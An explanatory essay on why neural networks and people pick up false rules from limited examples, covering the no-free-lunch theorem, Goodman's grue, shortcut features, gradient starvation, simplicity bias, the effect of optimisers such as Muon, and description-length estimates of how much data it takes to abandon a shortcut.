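# How neural networks and people learn false rules from incomplete data

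## Why a set of examples never settles the rule

Learning from examples means working out a general rule from a limited number of cases. A toddler hears the word "dog" for four or five animals and starts using it for others. A program processes several thousand X-rays that doctors have labeled healthy or diseased, then classifies X-rays that no doctor has looked at. Philosophers call this induction, and they have argued about what justifies it since at least David Hume in the eighteenth century. Psychologists study it as concept learning, and computer scientists study it as machine learning. All three fields face the same problem, which is that more than one rule fits any limited set of examples, and two rules that agree on every case so far can disagree on the next.

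An *example* is a case paired with its correct answer, called its *label*. A photograph might have the label "avocado", and the sum 2 + 3 has the label 5. A *rule* is anything that assigns a label to every possible case, including cases nobody has seen yet. Whoever sets the task or collects the data usually has one rule in mind, the *intended rule*. A *false rule* fits all or most of the examples but gives different labels from the intended rule on other cases. An example on which the two rules differ is a *counterexample* to the false rule.

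### How a neural network learns from examples

A *neural network* is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Its input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, passes through layers of simple units to produce an answer. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The weights determine what the network does. Before training they are random, so the answers are useless.

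Training needs a *training set*, which is a collection of labelled examples, and a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's answers lie from the labels. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. For every weight $w$, the computer works out how the loss $L$ would change if $w$ rose slightly, and then moves $w$ a little way in the direction that makes $L$ smaller:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

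Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this many thousands or millions of times.

In its plain form, the loss depends only on the network's answers to the training examples and doesn't refer to the intended rule. Two settings of the weights that give the same answers to those examples therefore have the same loss, even if they differ on every other case. Engineers often add a penalty that favours some settings over others, but that penalty comes from the engineers, not the examples.

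To find out whether a network has learned more than its training examples, engineers hold back a *test set*, labelled examples that play no part in training. How much a test set reveals depends on where its examples come from. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) reviews the mathematical theories of when a learner will do well on new data. The classical theories assume that training cases and new cases come independently from the same source. Under *distribution shift*, when the new cases differ from the old ones, those theories give no general guarantee that the learner will do well.

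### Eight kinds of oatmeal

A small case shows how much the examples leave open. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes-or-no features: whether it is hot, whether it is brightly coloured and whether it reeks. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to label all eight, and each is a possible rule.

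Suppose the learner has tried six of the eight kinds and found none of them tasty. The two kinds left are both hot and bright; one reeks and the other does not. Of the 256 labellings, 252 contradict at least one of the six bowls. Four survive:

| Rule | Hot, bright, no smell | Hot, bright, reeking |
|---|---|---|
| No oatmeal is tasty | not tasty | not tasty |
| Hot, bright oatmeal is tasty | tasty | tasty |
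| Hot, bright oatmeal is tasty unless it reeks | tasty | not tasty |
| Hot, bright oatmeal is tasty only if it reeks | not tasty | tasty |

The six bad bowls fit "hot, bright oatmeal is tasty" as well as they fit "no oatmeal is tasty", because none of the six was both hot and bright. They therefore give the learner no reason to prefer either rule. Whichever of the four rules the learner picks, it will get both remaining bowls right if that rule is true, one right if either of two others is true, and neither right if the last is true.

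More data rules out some labellings, but more than one still fits until the learner has seen every case. After the seventh bowl, two labellings remain. The eighth reduces them to one, but by then there are no bowls left to predict. In larger problems, the number of remaining labellings can be far greater. Twenty yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 kinds of object, and a learner that has seen a million of them still has $2^{48,576}$ labellings that fit the data.

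So a learner that makes a prediction about an unseen bowl relies on something besides the data. Researchers call this its *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, describe it by its effects, as the functions a learning algorithm tends to learn when it extrapolates from limited data. The term is neutral, since a learner without an inductive bias could only repeat what it had already seen.

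The oatmeal example also shows that a bias can help a learner settle on a rule after fewer examples, but that the rule may be false. Suppose the learner considers only rules that mention at most one feature. There are eight of these: everything is tasty, nothing is, or the tasty bowls are exactly the hot, cold, bright, dull, reeking or odourless ones. One bad bowl that is cold, dull and odourless eliminates four of the eight. Three more bad bowls, each like the first except that one is hot, one is bright and one is reeking, eliminate another three. After four bowls the restricted learner has only one rule left, "no oatmeal is tasty", while the unrestricted learner still had four rules after six bowls. But if hot, bright oatmeal is tasty, that one rule is false. The first hot, bright bowl will contradict it, and since the earlier bowls eliminated the other seven rules, the learner will have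 no rule that fits all five bowls.

A neural network's implicit bias comes from how its units connect, its random starting weights, its training procedure and any earlier training data. Ilievski and colleagues suggest that much of people's bias is common-sense knowledge about objects and other people, which comes from evolution, experience or both.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer turned the oatmeal argument into a general result, the *no-free-lunch theorem*. Take any training set that leaves some cases out, and any learner at all. Measure the learner's error on the left-out cases, and average that error over all possible target functions (every way the true labels could run), with equal weight on each. For problems with two labels, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald write it, the average is always the same:

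$$\mathbf{E}_{f^* \sim \mathcal{U}}\left[L_{\overline{S}}(A(S))\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $A(S)$ is the rule that learner $A$ picks after training set $S$, $L_{\overline{S}}$ is the share of cases outside $S$ that a rule gets wrong, $f^*$ is the true labelling, and $\mathcal{U}$ gives every labelling the same probability. The table above shows the proof on a small scale. For each of the two unseen bowls, two of the surviving rules give "tasty" and two give "not tasty", so any answer is right exactly half the time.

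The equality holds even for very odd learners, such as one that expects a good bowl of oatmeal *because* the last two were bad. If a learner guesses whether the oatmeal will be good or bad on each of three mornings, based on the mornings before, there are 8 possible histories and $2^7 = 128$ possible guessing strategies. Every strategy is right all three times in exactly one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three others, and wrong all three times in the remaining one.

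The theorem's result depends on averaging over all 256 labellings with equal weight, which amounts to assuming that a separate coin flip decided the taste of each kind of bowl. Past bowls would then carry no information about new ones, so no learner could beat guessing. The theorem therefore does not rule out successful learning in a world with structure, where cases that share features tend to share labels.

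Wolpert knew that his average, which weights all possibilities equally, describes a world without structure. He argued that anyone who claims the real world favours their algorithm must show it, because there are as many ways of weighting the possibilities against the algorithm as for it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the burden of proof is Wolpert's. His claim that all algorithms are equivalent depends on the equal weighting, and he gives no good reason to accept that weighting, or even to suppose that the universe draws learning problems from any distribution. They keep a weaker claim that needs no averaging: for any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly while another learner does well. That seems the right part to keep. It means that every inductive bias helps in some situations and hurts in others, and it leaves open which situations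 the world contains.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured the structure in data by compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Coin-flip data almost never have a short program, and the chance that some program can save 21 bits or more on a random string is below one in a million. The researchers trained networks on a range of real datasets, then described each dataset's labels using a compressed copy of the network plus the bits needed to correct its errors. For most of the datasets, this description was much shorter than a list of the labels, so coin flips almost certainly did not produce them. They also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into the shape of images and fed them to networks designed for photographs. The networks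 still predicted well on new rows, which the researchers attributed to a general simplicity bias, a preference for rules that are simple by some stated measure. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows theoretically that a free lunch exists when simpler rules get more weight in the average than complicated ones.

These results explain why learning works as often as it does. They don't guarantee that a learner will find the intended rule from a particular dataset, because a false rule can also be simple, sometimes simpler than the intended one.

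### Memorising, using the wrong feature, stretching a rule too far

A network that classifies photographs as oranges or avocados can get new cases wrong in at least three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

A network can memorise its training photographs one by one, as a person learns telephone numbers, and then it has no rule to apply to a new photograph. An ordinary test set exposes this, because the loss is low on the training photographs and high on the held-back ones. The check fails if the test items have leaked into training. As an example, Ilievski and colleagues cite Li and Flanigan's finding that ChatGPT, in its early years, did surprisingly well on benchmarks published before its release and much worse on later ones. Memorising is a fault only when somebody wanted a rule, and some tasks, such as naming the capital of France, require it.

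A network can also learn a rule about the wrong feature. Ilievski and colleagues point out that a network could separate oranges from avocados by colour alone. This is a *shortcut*, a false rule based on a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. If every orange in the collection is orange and every avocado is green, the colour rule scores perfectly on the training set and on a test set from the same collection. Revealing the error takes a counterexample, such as an unripe green orange, rather than more photographs of ripe ones.

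A network can also *overgeneralise*, which means learning a rule that is correct for some cases and applying it where it no longer holds. A network that correctly recognises oranges by their shape and peel may label a grapefruit an orange with great confidence. Ilievski and colleagues describe such errors as confident false predictions that ignore an important difference. They give a more serious example, in which a model predicts something about an individual from the statistics of that person's demographic group. The statistics may be accurate for the group but not for the individual. People make the same mistake when they stereotype. To correct it, the learner needs examples that show where the rule stops holding, which examples from well within its range don't do.

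A single wrong answer rarely shows what caused it. A network that labels a lime an avocado may have relied on colour all along, or it may have learned avocados well but had no other green fruit in its training data.

### False by comparison with what?

If a rule fits every example, we can call it false only by comparing it with something other than those examples. Two thought experiments from philosophy show what that something is.

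The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in the mid-twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Nelson Goodman* (2014) defines a thing as grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time $t$, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before $t$. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the first rule predicts that an emerald first examined after $t$ will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue.

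Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be dismissed for mentioning a date, because which definitions need a date depends on which words are taken as basic. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as the basic words, "green" is the word that needs a date, since it means grue if examined before $t$ and bleen otherwise. Goodman's solution was that people prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning they have used it in many more past predictions. This describes how people choose but does not prove them right. In machine learning, such a preference is called an inductive bias.

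Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein gives an example from arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes it for a person who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57. "Quaddition", or "quus", gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and 5 in all other cases. Every sum this person has done fits both "plus" and "quus", but for 68 + 57, "plus" gives 125 and "quus" gives 5. Kripke used the example to ask whether any fact about a person makes it true that they meant one function and not the other, which is a deeper problem than a shortage of evidence, but this section needs only the arithmetic.

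A pupil who answers 5 has contradicted nothing on the worksheets. The answer is wrong because the teacher meant addition, and if the teacher had meant quaddition, 125 would be wrong. With emeralds, observations after $t$ will settle the matter. When people assign the labels, they settle it by stating which answer they want in the disputed case. A network that has learned a false rule may therefore have zero training loss, in which case its score on the training set would not reveal the error.

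The examples fit both the rule that the learner chose and the rules that it passed over, so they cannot explain the choice. Yet networks and people often choose with great regularity, so something other than the examples must guide each learner's choice.

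## Which rule gradient descent learns first

When several rules fit the training examples, gradient descent tends to settle on the one it can learn fastest. How fast it learns a rule depends partly on how well the rule's feature predicts the labels and partly on how strong that feature is in the input. Even in a model with only two weights, gradient descent can quickly learn a feature that predicts the labels poorly if its signal is strong.

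### Two features and two weights

Suppose every example has a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and two features. The intended feature always equals the label. The other feature, $a$, equals the label with probability $\alpha$ and has the opposite sign otherwise. Researchers call a feature that a shortcut relies on, like $a$, *spurious*. In photographs of birds, $y$ might be the type of bird (waterbird or landbird), the intended feature the bird itself, and $a$ the background. A waterbird photographed on land has $a = -y$, so it is a counterexample to the false rule "go by the background".

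The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

$$f = w_c\,\beta_c\,y + w_s\,\beta_s\,a$$

The model's answer is the sign of $f$. Training changes the weights $w_c$ and $w_s$, which start at zero. The scales $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ are fixed and represent how large each feature is in the input. For example, a background that fills most of the photograph has a larger scale than a small bird.

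With the squared loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(f-y)^2$, averaged over the data, gradient descent pushes the weights in these directions:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = \beta_c\left[1 - w_c\beta_c - (2\alpha-1)\,w_s\beta_s\right]$$

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_s} = \beta_s\left[(2\alpha-1)(1 - w_c\beta_c) - w_s\beta_s\right]$$

The factor $2\alpha-1$ is the share of examples on which $a$ agrees with the label minus the share on which it disagrees. At the start, when both weights are zero, the two expressions reduce to $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)$, so the weight with the larger expression grows faster. The model multiplies each weight by its scale again to get the output, so the contributions to the output, $w_c\beta_c$ and $w_s\beta_s$, start growing at rates $\beta_c^2$ and $\beta_s^2(2\alpha-1)$.

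Let $\beta_c = 1$ and $\beta_s = 3$. The spurious contribution then starts out larger whenever $9(2\alpha-1) > 1$, or $\alpha > 5/9$. So a background that matches the bird in only 56% of the photographs can contribute more early in training than a feature that matches in all of them.

Now suppose the training data contain no counterexamples, so $\alpha = 1$. Both square brackets then equal the remaining error, so at every step $w_s$ grows three times as fast as $w_c$, and its contribution to the output grows nine times as fast. Training stops when the contributions add up to 1, with 0.1 from the intended feature and 0.9 from the spurious one, the background. The loss is then zero, but on a counterexample the output is $0.1y - 0.9y = -0.8y$, which has the wrong sign, so the model misclassifies every counterexample. More training on the same data won't help, because the gradient is also zero.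 The weights $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$ would also give zero loss, and would classify every example correctly, including counterexamples. But gradient descent from zero goes to the nearest point with zero loss, which relies mostly on the spurious feature because a larger feature needs a smaller weight to produce the same output.

With $\alpha = 0.95$, one example in twenty is a counterexample. This is what happens with a step size of 0.01, where the last two columns give the output multiplied by the correct label, so that a negative number is a wrong answer:

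| Step | Intended contribution | Spurious contribution | Ordinary example | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.92 | −0.62 |
| 323 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relies more on the false rule than on the true one, most strongly around step 40. By then the loss has dropped from 0.5 to 0.07, and the counterexamples, 5% of the data, account for about 95% of the remaining loss. With counterexamples in the data, the gradient is zero only at $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$, so the weights keep changing until the spurious feature contributes nothing, which takes much longer than learning the false rule did. Accuracy on the training data stays at exactly 95% from step 1 to step 322, so an engineer who watched only accuracy might well conclude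 that training had finished. With one counterexample per thousand, the model needs about 16,300 steps to get the counterexamples right.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a version of this account for the beginning of training in very wide networks. They use the logistic loss, which is standard for classification, and write $\beta$ for the strength of a feature's effect on the output, which corresponds to the square of the scale used above. The intended and spurious parts of the output start growing at rates $\beta_c/2$ and $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)/2$. If the spurious rate is higher, the expected loss at first falls on ordinary examples but rises above its starting value on counterexamples. The proof assumes that separate sets of weights handle the two features. Fazla and Hashemi saw the same pattern when they trained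 a standard image classifier on a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds. In its output for landbirds on land, the part due to the background levelled off much sooner than the part due to the bird.

### Easy features against predictive ones

A real network has to extract features from pixels or words instead of multiplying each given feature by a single number $\beta$, and some features take more work to extract than others. Finding a point's horizontal position takes one multiplication, while detecting whether the point is inside one of three bands requires combining several units.

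*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) reviews experiments on whether networks favour features that are easy to extract or features that predict well. Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which either of two coordinates was enough to determine the label. Separating the classes took a single straight cut on one coordinate and a more complicated pattern of slabs on the other. Networks relied on the coordinate with the straight cut, even when it left a narrower gap between the classes. Hermann and colleagues use *availability* to mean whatever makes a network likely to use a feature, apart from how well the feature predicts. They found that nonlinear models, especially deep ones, were more biased towards available features, and described linear models as unbiased. The two-feature model above is unbiased only if its training data include counterexamples and it is trained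 to the end.

The trade-off also appears in photographs. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) split images of textures such as tissue samples, fabrics and terrain into frequency components. Low frequencies carry gradual changes such as shading, and high frequencies carry fine detail. The networks based most of their decisions on a few low-frequency components. When the researchers deleted those components from the training and test images and retrained the networks from scratch, accuracy rose by as much as 10%. The fine detail was the better predictor, but the networks had made little use of it when they could learn from shading. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images of everyday objects, accuracy rose by only 0.6%, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the kind of image.

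### Gradient starvation

Learning one feature quickly can also stop a network from learning another. With the logistic loss, the push that an example exerts on the weights is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

where $m$ is the *margin*, the output multiplied by the correct label. An example about which the network is undecided has $m = 0$ and pushes with strength 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised the margin to 5, the strength is 0.0067, about 75 times weaker. The example may contain a second, better feature, but it now gives the network hardly any reason to learn it.

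*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*. It analyses two features of the same class, one present in every example and the other in only some. The common feature reduces the gradient that the rare one needs, so the network learns the rare one more slowly. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows a starker case with points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training didn't bring the curved boundary back, and neither did several standard penalties, a different optimiser or a different architecture.

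The two-feature model without counterexamples is a small example of starvation. The intended feature's contribution stopped growing at 0.1 because the spurious feature had already removed the error that would have increased it further. Counterexamples prevent this because the easy feature gets them wrong, so the error on them grows as the model relies on that feature more.

### Depth makes a head start larger

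In the two-feature model, both weights grow from the first step, but at different speeds. Adding a layer changes this because each feature's contribution becomes a product of two weights, and while both are small, each slows the other's growth.

Take a single feature of strength $s$ and a network with two layers and no nonlinear units. If the two weights start out equal, their product $x$ follows

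$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2x(s-x)$$

While $x$ is tiny, it grows exponentially at rate $2s$. Suppose two independent features have strengths 3 and 1, and both products start at 0.0001. The stronger feature is half learned at time 1.7, when the weaker one has reached 0.3% of its final value. The weaker one isn't half learned until time 4.6. The network therefore learns the features almost one after the other, even though their strengths differ only by a factor of three.

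*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) sets out the general result for two-layer linear networks with small initial weights. Gradient descent learns the patterns linking inputs to outputs one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. After the network learns one pattern, the loss stays nearly flat until the next has grown enough to affect the output. These flat stretches occur near saddle points, and the time to leave one is proportional to $1/s$, where $s$ is the strength of the next pattern.

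Networks with nonlinear units behave similarly. Kalimeris and colleagues, whose work Lai and Jin also review, found that early in training a linear classifier accounts for most of what a deep network has learned, and that the network learns more complicated functions later. Other studies, surveyed in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), found that networks often learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones. The early rule can be correct, but learning in this order becomes a problem when a spurious feature is the simpler one and fits most of the examples before the network learns anything else.

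### A proof for the XOR problem

The derivations so far rely on linear models or on approximations that treat a network as nearly linear. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that ordinary training favors a false rule in a nonlinear network. SGD, or *stochastic gradient descent*, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

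Each input in their problem is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called XOR ("exclusive or"). Neither number predicts the label on its own, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, the counterexamples. The other $d-3$ numbers are random noise. The network has two layers of weights, and gradient descent trains both, using fresh examples at every step.

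According to the theorem, after a stated number of steps, with probability close to 1, the network's accuracy is at least $1-d^{-C}$ on ordinary examples and at most $d^{-C}$ on counterexamples, for some positive constant $C$. As $d$ grows, the network gets nearly every ordinary example right and nearly every counterexample wrong. The result holds at roughly the number of examples from which the same kind of network learns XOR when there is no spurious feature, so a lack of data doesn't explain the errors.

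The proof shows that, very early in training, each unit's weight on the spurious number takes the same sign as that unit's output weight. The spurious and XOR parts then both grow exponentially, but the XOR part starts with a push smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, so it falls far behind. Soon the network's output depends on the spurious number alone. For most of the remaining training, large margins on the ordinary examples slow the spurious part's growth and also hold back the XOR part, much as in gradient starvation.

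The theorem has demanding assumptions. The starting weights and the learning rate must be small, and the batches must be large. Most importantly, the share of counterexamples must be far below $1/\log d$, so it must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. Because this condition describes a limit, it doesn't give a percentage for a network of a given size. LaBonte and Muthukumar need this condition only for the long final stage, where it guarantees that the spurious feature keeps growing.

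If the share of counterexamples stays fixed, the outcome can be different. In simulations with $d = 100$ and enough counterexamples, the spurious weights grew, then shrank, and several units picked up XOR. The network ended up with one group of units for XOR and another for the spurious feature, which it never entirely lost. The only theory for this case is an idealised analysis of a single unit, in which the XOR part grows at rate

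$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is about 0.40 with 10% counterexamples and 0.09 with 1%, so the false rule persists longer when counterexamples are rarer. The linear model showed the same pattern.

### Where the preference for simple rules comes from

Studies of simplicity bias measure simplicity in several ways, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* points out that these aren't equivalent. One measure is how rapidly a function's output varies as its input changes. Another is how far a compression program can shorten a list of the function's outputs. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses description length, which is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to correct its errors.

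Researchers also disagree about what causes the bias. The results above suggest that gradient descent produces it by learning strong, simple patterns first. But gradient descent can't be the whole explanation, because many networks with random weights show the same preference before any training.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and Hartmann (2024) examined untrained networks and found that random weights produce some functions far more often than others. In common designs, the bias is strongly towards simple functions. They traced this to particular components: the ReLU unit (which passes on positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero), connections that skip layers, and a step that rescales the signals within a layer. With other components, they could build networks biased towards any level of complexity. Simplicity bias therefore comes from the components engineers chose and isn't inherent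 to neural networks.

An untrained network's bias might still have little to do with what training finds. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, a preprint whose published version followed in 2025, tested the connection on functions small enough to analyse fully. Each function takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore $2^{128}$ functions. The researchers drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed. The probability of a function $f$ fell roughly exponentially with its complexity $K(f)$, in line with a bound found earlier for ReLU networks:

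$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants, and $K$ measures how well the list of 128 outputs compresses. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, about as $2^K$, so a learner that picked evenly among all functions would almost always pick a complicated one. In an ordinary network, the exponential in the formula roughly cancels this growth, so simple functions have a real chance of being picked.

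Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias toward simple functions. They used networks with tanh units and drew the starting weights from a wider range, which makes complicated functions more likely. They trained networks with strong and weak bias on 64 of the 128 inputs until both made no errors on those inputs, then tested them on the other 64. The weakly biased network did much worse than the strongly biased one when the target function was simple, and both did badly when it was very complicated. A learner with no bias, choosing at random among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance, as the no-free-lunch theorem predicts.

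Changing the starting weights also changes the path gradient descent takes, so the drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that architecture is responsible. The researchers found more persuasive evidence by predicting how often trained networks would end up at each level of complexity. They used only the random-weight probabilities and the fit to the data, with no reference to gradient descent, and their predictions matched the main trends. They also noticed that the strongly biased network usually settled on a function simpler than the target, so the bias that made it generalise well also led it to false rules.

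A related proposal, the *volume hypothesis*, is that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data take up far more of the space of possible settings, so almost any search method would find one. Lai and Jin describe experiments by Chiang and colleagues, who trained networks without gradients and reached similar accuracy to gradient descent. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) describe later tests with conflicting results. Peleg and Hein drew weights at random until they fitted up to 32 training examples, and the resulting networks did worse on new data than networks trained by gradient descent. Yang and colleagues, using a technique from physics and much larger training sets, found that most weight settings that fitted the training data did about as well on new data as gradient descent's solutions, or better.

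Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, so "room" could be measured by counting settings of the weights. There were far too many settings to list, so they estimated the counts with an algorithm that moves between settings by flipping a few weights at a time. The algorithm penalizes combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The size of the penalty needed to even out the visits gives an estimate of how many settings produce each combination. They tested three architectures on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, with 30, 300 and 600 training examples. Gradient descent's advantage over a randomly chosen network that fit the training examples generally shrank as the number of examples increased.

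That makes the positions easier to reconcile. The architecture determines how much of weight space each function occupies, so the architecture and volume explanations are largely the same explanation at two levels. Pakman and colleagues treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, because whether a function generalises well depends on which new cases it is tested on. Gradient descent adds another bias, which seems to matter most when data are scarce. The evidence for these separate roles comes from small networks with two-valued weights and at most 600 examples. It also concerns average accuracy on new data from the same source, where a shortcut can score as well as the intended rule.

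### Changing the optimiser

If the optimiser has its own bias, switching optimisers while keeping the architecture and data fixed should change which feature a network relies on. Dragutinović and colleagues made this comparison with Muon, a recent optimiser that engineers have adopted for its speed, including for the language model DeepSeek-V4. Ordinary gradient descent takes large steps in directions where the gradient is strong and small steps where it is weak. Muon adjusts each update so that the steps in all its directions are about the same size.

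In the linear theory, a simplified Muon learns every feature at the same rate until it is fully learned. At time $t$, it has learned a feature of strength $s$ to strength $\min(t^2, s)$. For the features of strength 3 and 1 used earlier, the weaker one is fully learned at time 1, when the stronger one is a third learned. Gradient descent finished learning the stronger feature before it made much progress on the weaker one.

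To see how this affects the learning of a spurious feature, the researchers added one bright pixel to pictures of handwritten digits, in a different place for each digit. A network could then classify a picture by either the digit's shape or the pixel's position. They trained a small image network with SGD and another with Muon, then tested both on pictures without the pixel and on pictures with the pixel in a different digit's position. At the standard brightness, the SGD network relied on shape alone for much longer than the Muon network did, and it still favoured shape at the end of training. The Muon network ended up favouring the pixel.

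They then varied the pixel's brightness. SGD reached higher accuracy on digits alone when the pixel was faint, and Muon did when it was brighter. Their explanation fits the two-feature model, with brightness corresponding to $\beta_s$. SGD learns the strongest feature first, which protects the network from the pixel as long as the digit is stronger. Once the pixel is stronger, SGD learns the false rule first, while Muon learns both features at the same pace. The experiment contradicts earlier papers' general claim that SGD's simplicity bias makes it worse than Muon when spurious features are present.

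Learning patterns one at a time can also help a network find a rule that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The network trained with SGD could count in steps of −2, which it was not trained on, nearly as well as in steps of 2. The network trained with Muon did poorly on steps of −2, apparently because it had learned each step size mostly separately.

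Each of these experiments took minutes on a single processor, and the researchers don't claim that the results carry over to large models. Plain SGD is too unstable for training at that scale, so nobody has yet made the same comparison there.

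## How many examples it takes to give up a false rule

In the two-feature model, extra training steps removed the false rule as long as the data contained some counterexamples. That model had only two weights, so it could not store exceptions. A larger network can keep the false rule and memorise the counterexamples in its training set one by one. Its loss is then close to zero, so further training on the same data may change little. More data can still help, because keeping the false rule means memorising each new counterexample, while the intended rule covers them all. Marty and colleagues use description length to work out how much data is needed for the network to give up the false rule.

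### The cost of a rule and the cost of its errors

Imagine two people who have the same photographs, but only one of them has the labels. She wants to send the labels to the other in as few bits as possible. She can send a rule first, and then whatever the rule leaves uncertain. If the rule gives the correct label a probability $p$, that label takes another $-\log_2 p$ bits. This comes to 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5, about 0.015 bits when it is 0.99, and 6.6 bits when it is 0.01, so confident mistakes are expensive. For $N$ examples, and leaving out an amount that is the same for every rule, she can expect to send

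$$C(N) = L + N D$$

bits. Here $L$ is the number of bits needed to state the rule. $D$ is the rule's excess error, meaning the average number of bits per label beyond what someone who knew the true probabilities would need.

Marty and colleagues propose that a trained network behaves as if it had picked the rule with the smallest total. Gradient descent doesn't compute these lengths, so this is a claim about where training ends up. A false rule that is short but makes errors has a small $L_{\text{false}}$ and a large $D_{\text{false}}$. If the intended rule is longer and more accurate, the two totals are equal when

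$$L_{\text{false}} + N D_{\text{false}} = L_{\text{intended}} + N D_{\text{intended}}$$

and solving for $N$ gives the switching point:

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{intended}} - L_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{false}} - D_{\text{intended}}}$$

The numerator is the number of extra bits needed to state the intended rule, and the denominator is the number of bits that rule saves on each label. Suppose the false rule takes 100 bits to state and has an excess error of 0.30 bits per label, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and has an excess error of 0.05 bits per label. Then $N^* = 900/0.25 = 3{,}600$.

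| Examples | Total for the false rule (bits) | Total for the intended rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 130 | 1,005 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,050 |
| 3,600 | 1,180 | 1,180 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | 1,500 |

The formula also shows what rare counterexamples cost. Suppose the intended rule makes no errors and the false rule is a shortcut that fails on a share $q$ of the examples. A learner that relies on the shortcut, and is exactly as confident as it should be, pays $-q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ bits per label. With the same 900-bit difference in length, the switching points are:

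| Share of counterexamples | Shortcut's cost per label (bits) | Examples needed | Counterexamples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.81 | 1,110 | 277 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 3,140 | 157 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 11,140 | 111 |
| None | 0 | no number is enough | none |

When counterexamples are rare, the learner relies more heavily on the shortcut, so each failure takes more bits to encode and the learner needs fewer failures to give the shortcut up. But the dataset has to be ten times as large to contain those failures.

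### Why more data can also hurt

A false rule sometimes predicts the training labels better than the intended rule does. Suppose the photographs of birds came from several nature reserves, and each reserve's photographs had distinctive lighting and camera marks. A network could learn to recognise the reserve and then use patterns specific to it, such as which birds stand on which backgrounds. That rule is long because it includes details of every reserve. It can still predict the training labels better than the bird's shape does, especially if some birds are hard to see, but it may fail at a new reserve.

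If the example above also includes such a rule, with a length of 5,000 bits and no excess error, that rule takes fewer total bits than the intended rule after $(5{,}000 - 1{,}000)/0.05 = 80{,}000$ examples. The learner therefore uses the shortcut up to 3,600 examples, the intended rule from there to 80,000, and the reserve-by-reserve rule after that. If the reserve-by-reserve rule were shorter than 1,180 bits, the learner would switch to it from the shortcut and never use the intended rule.

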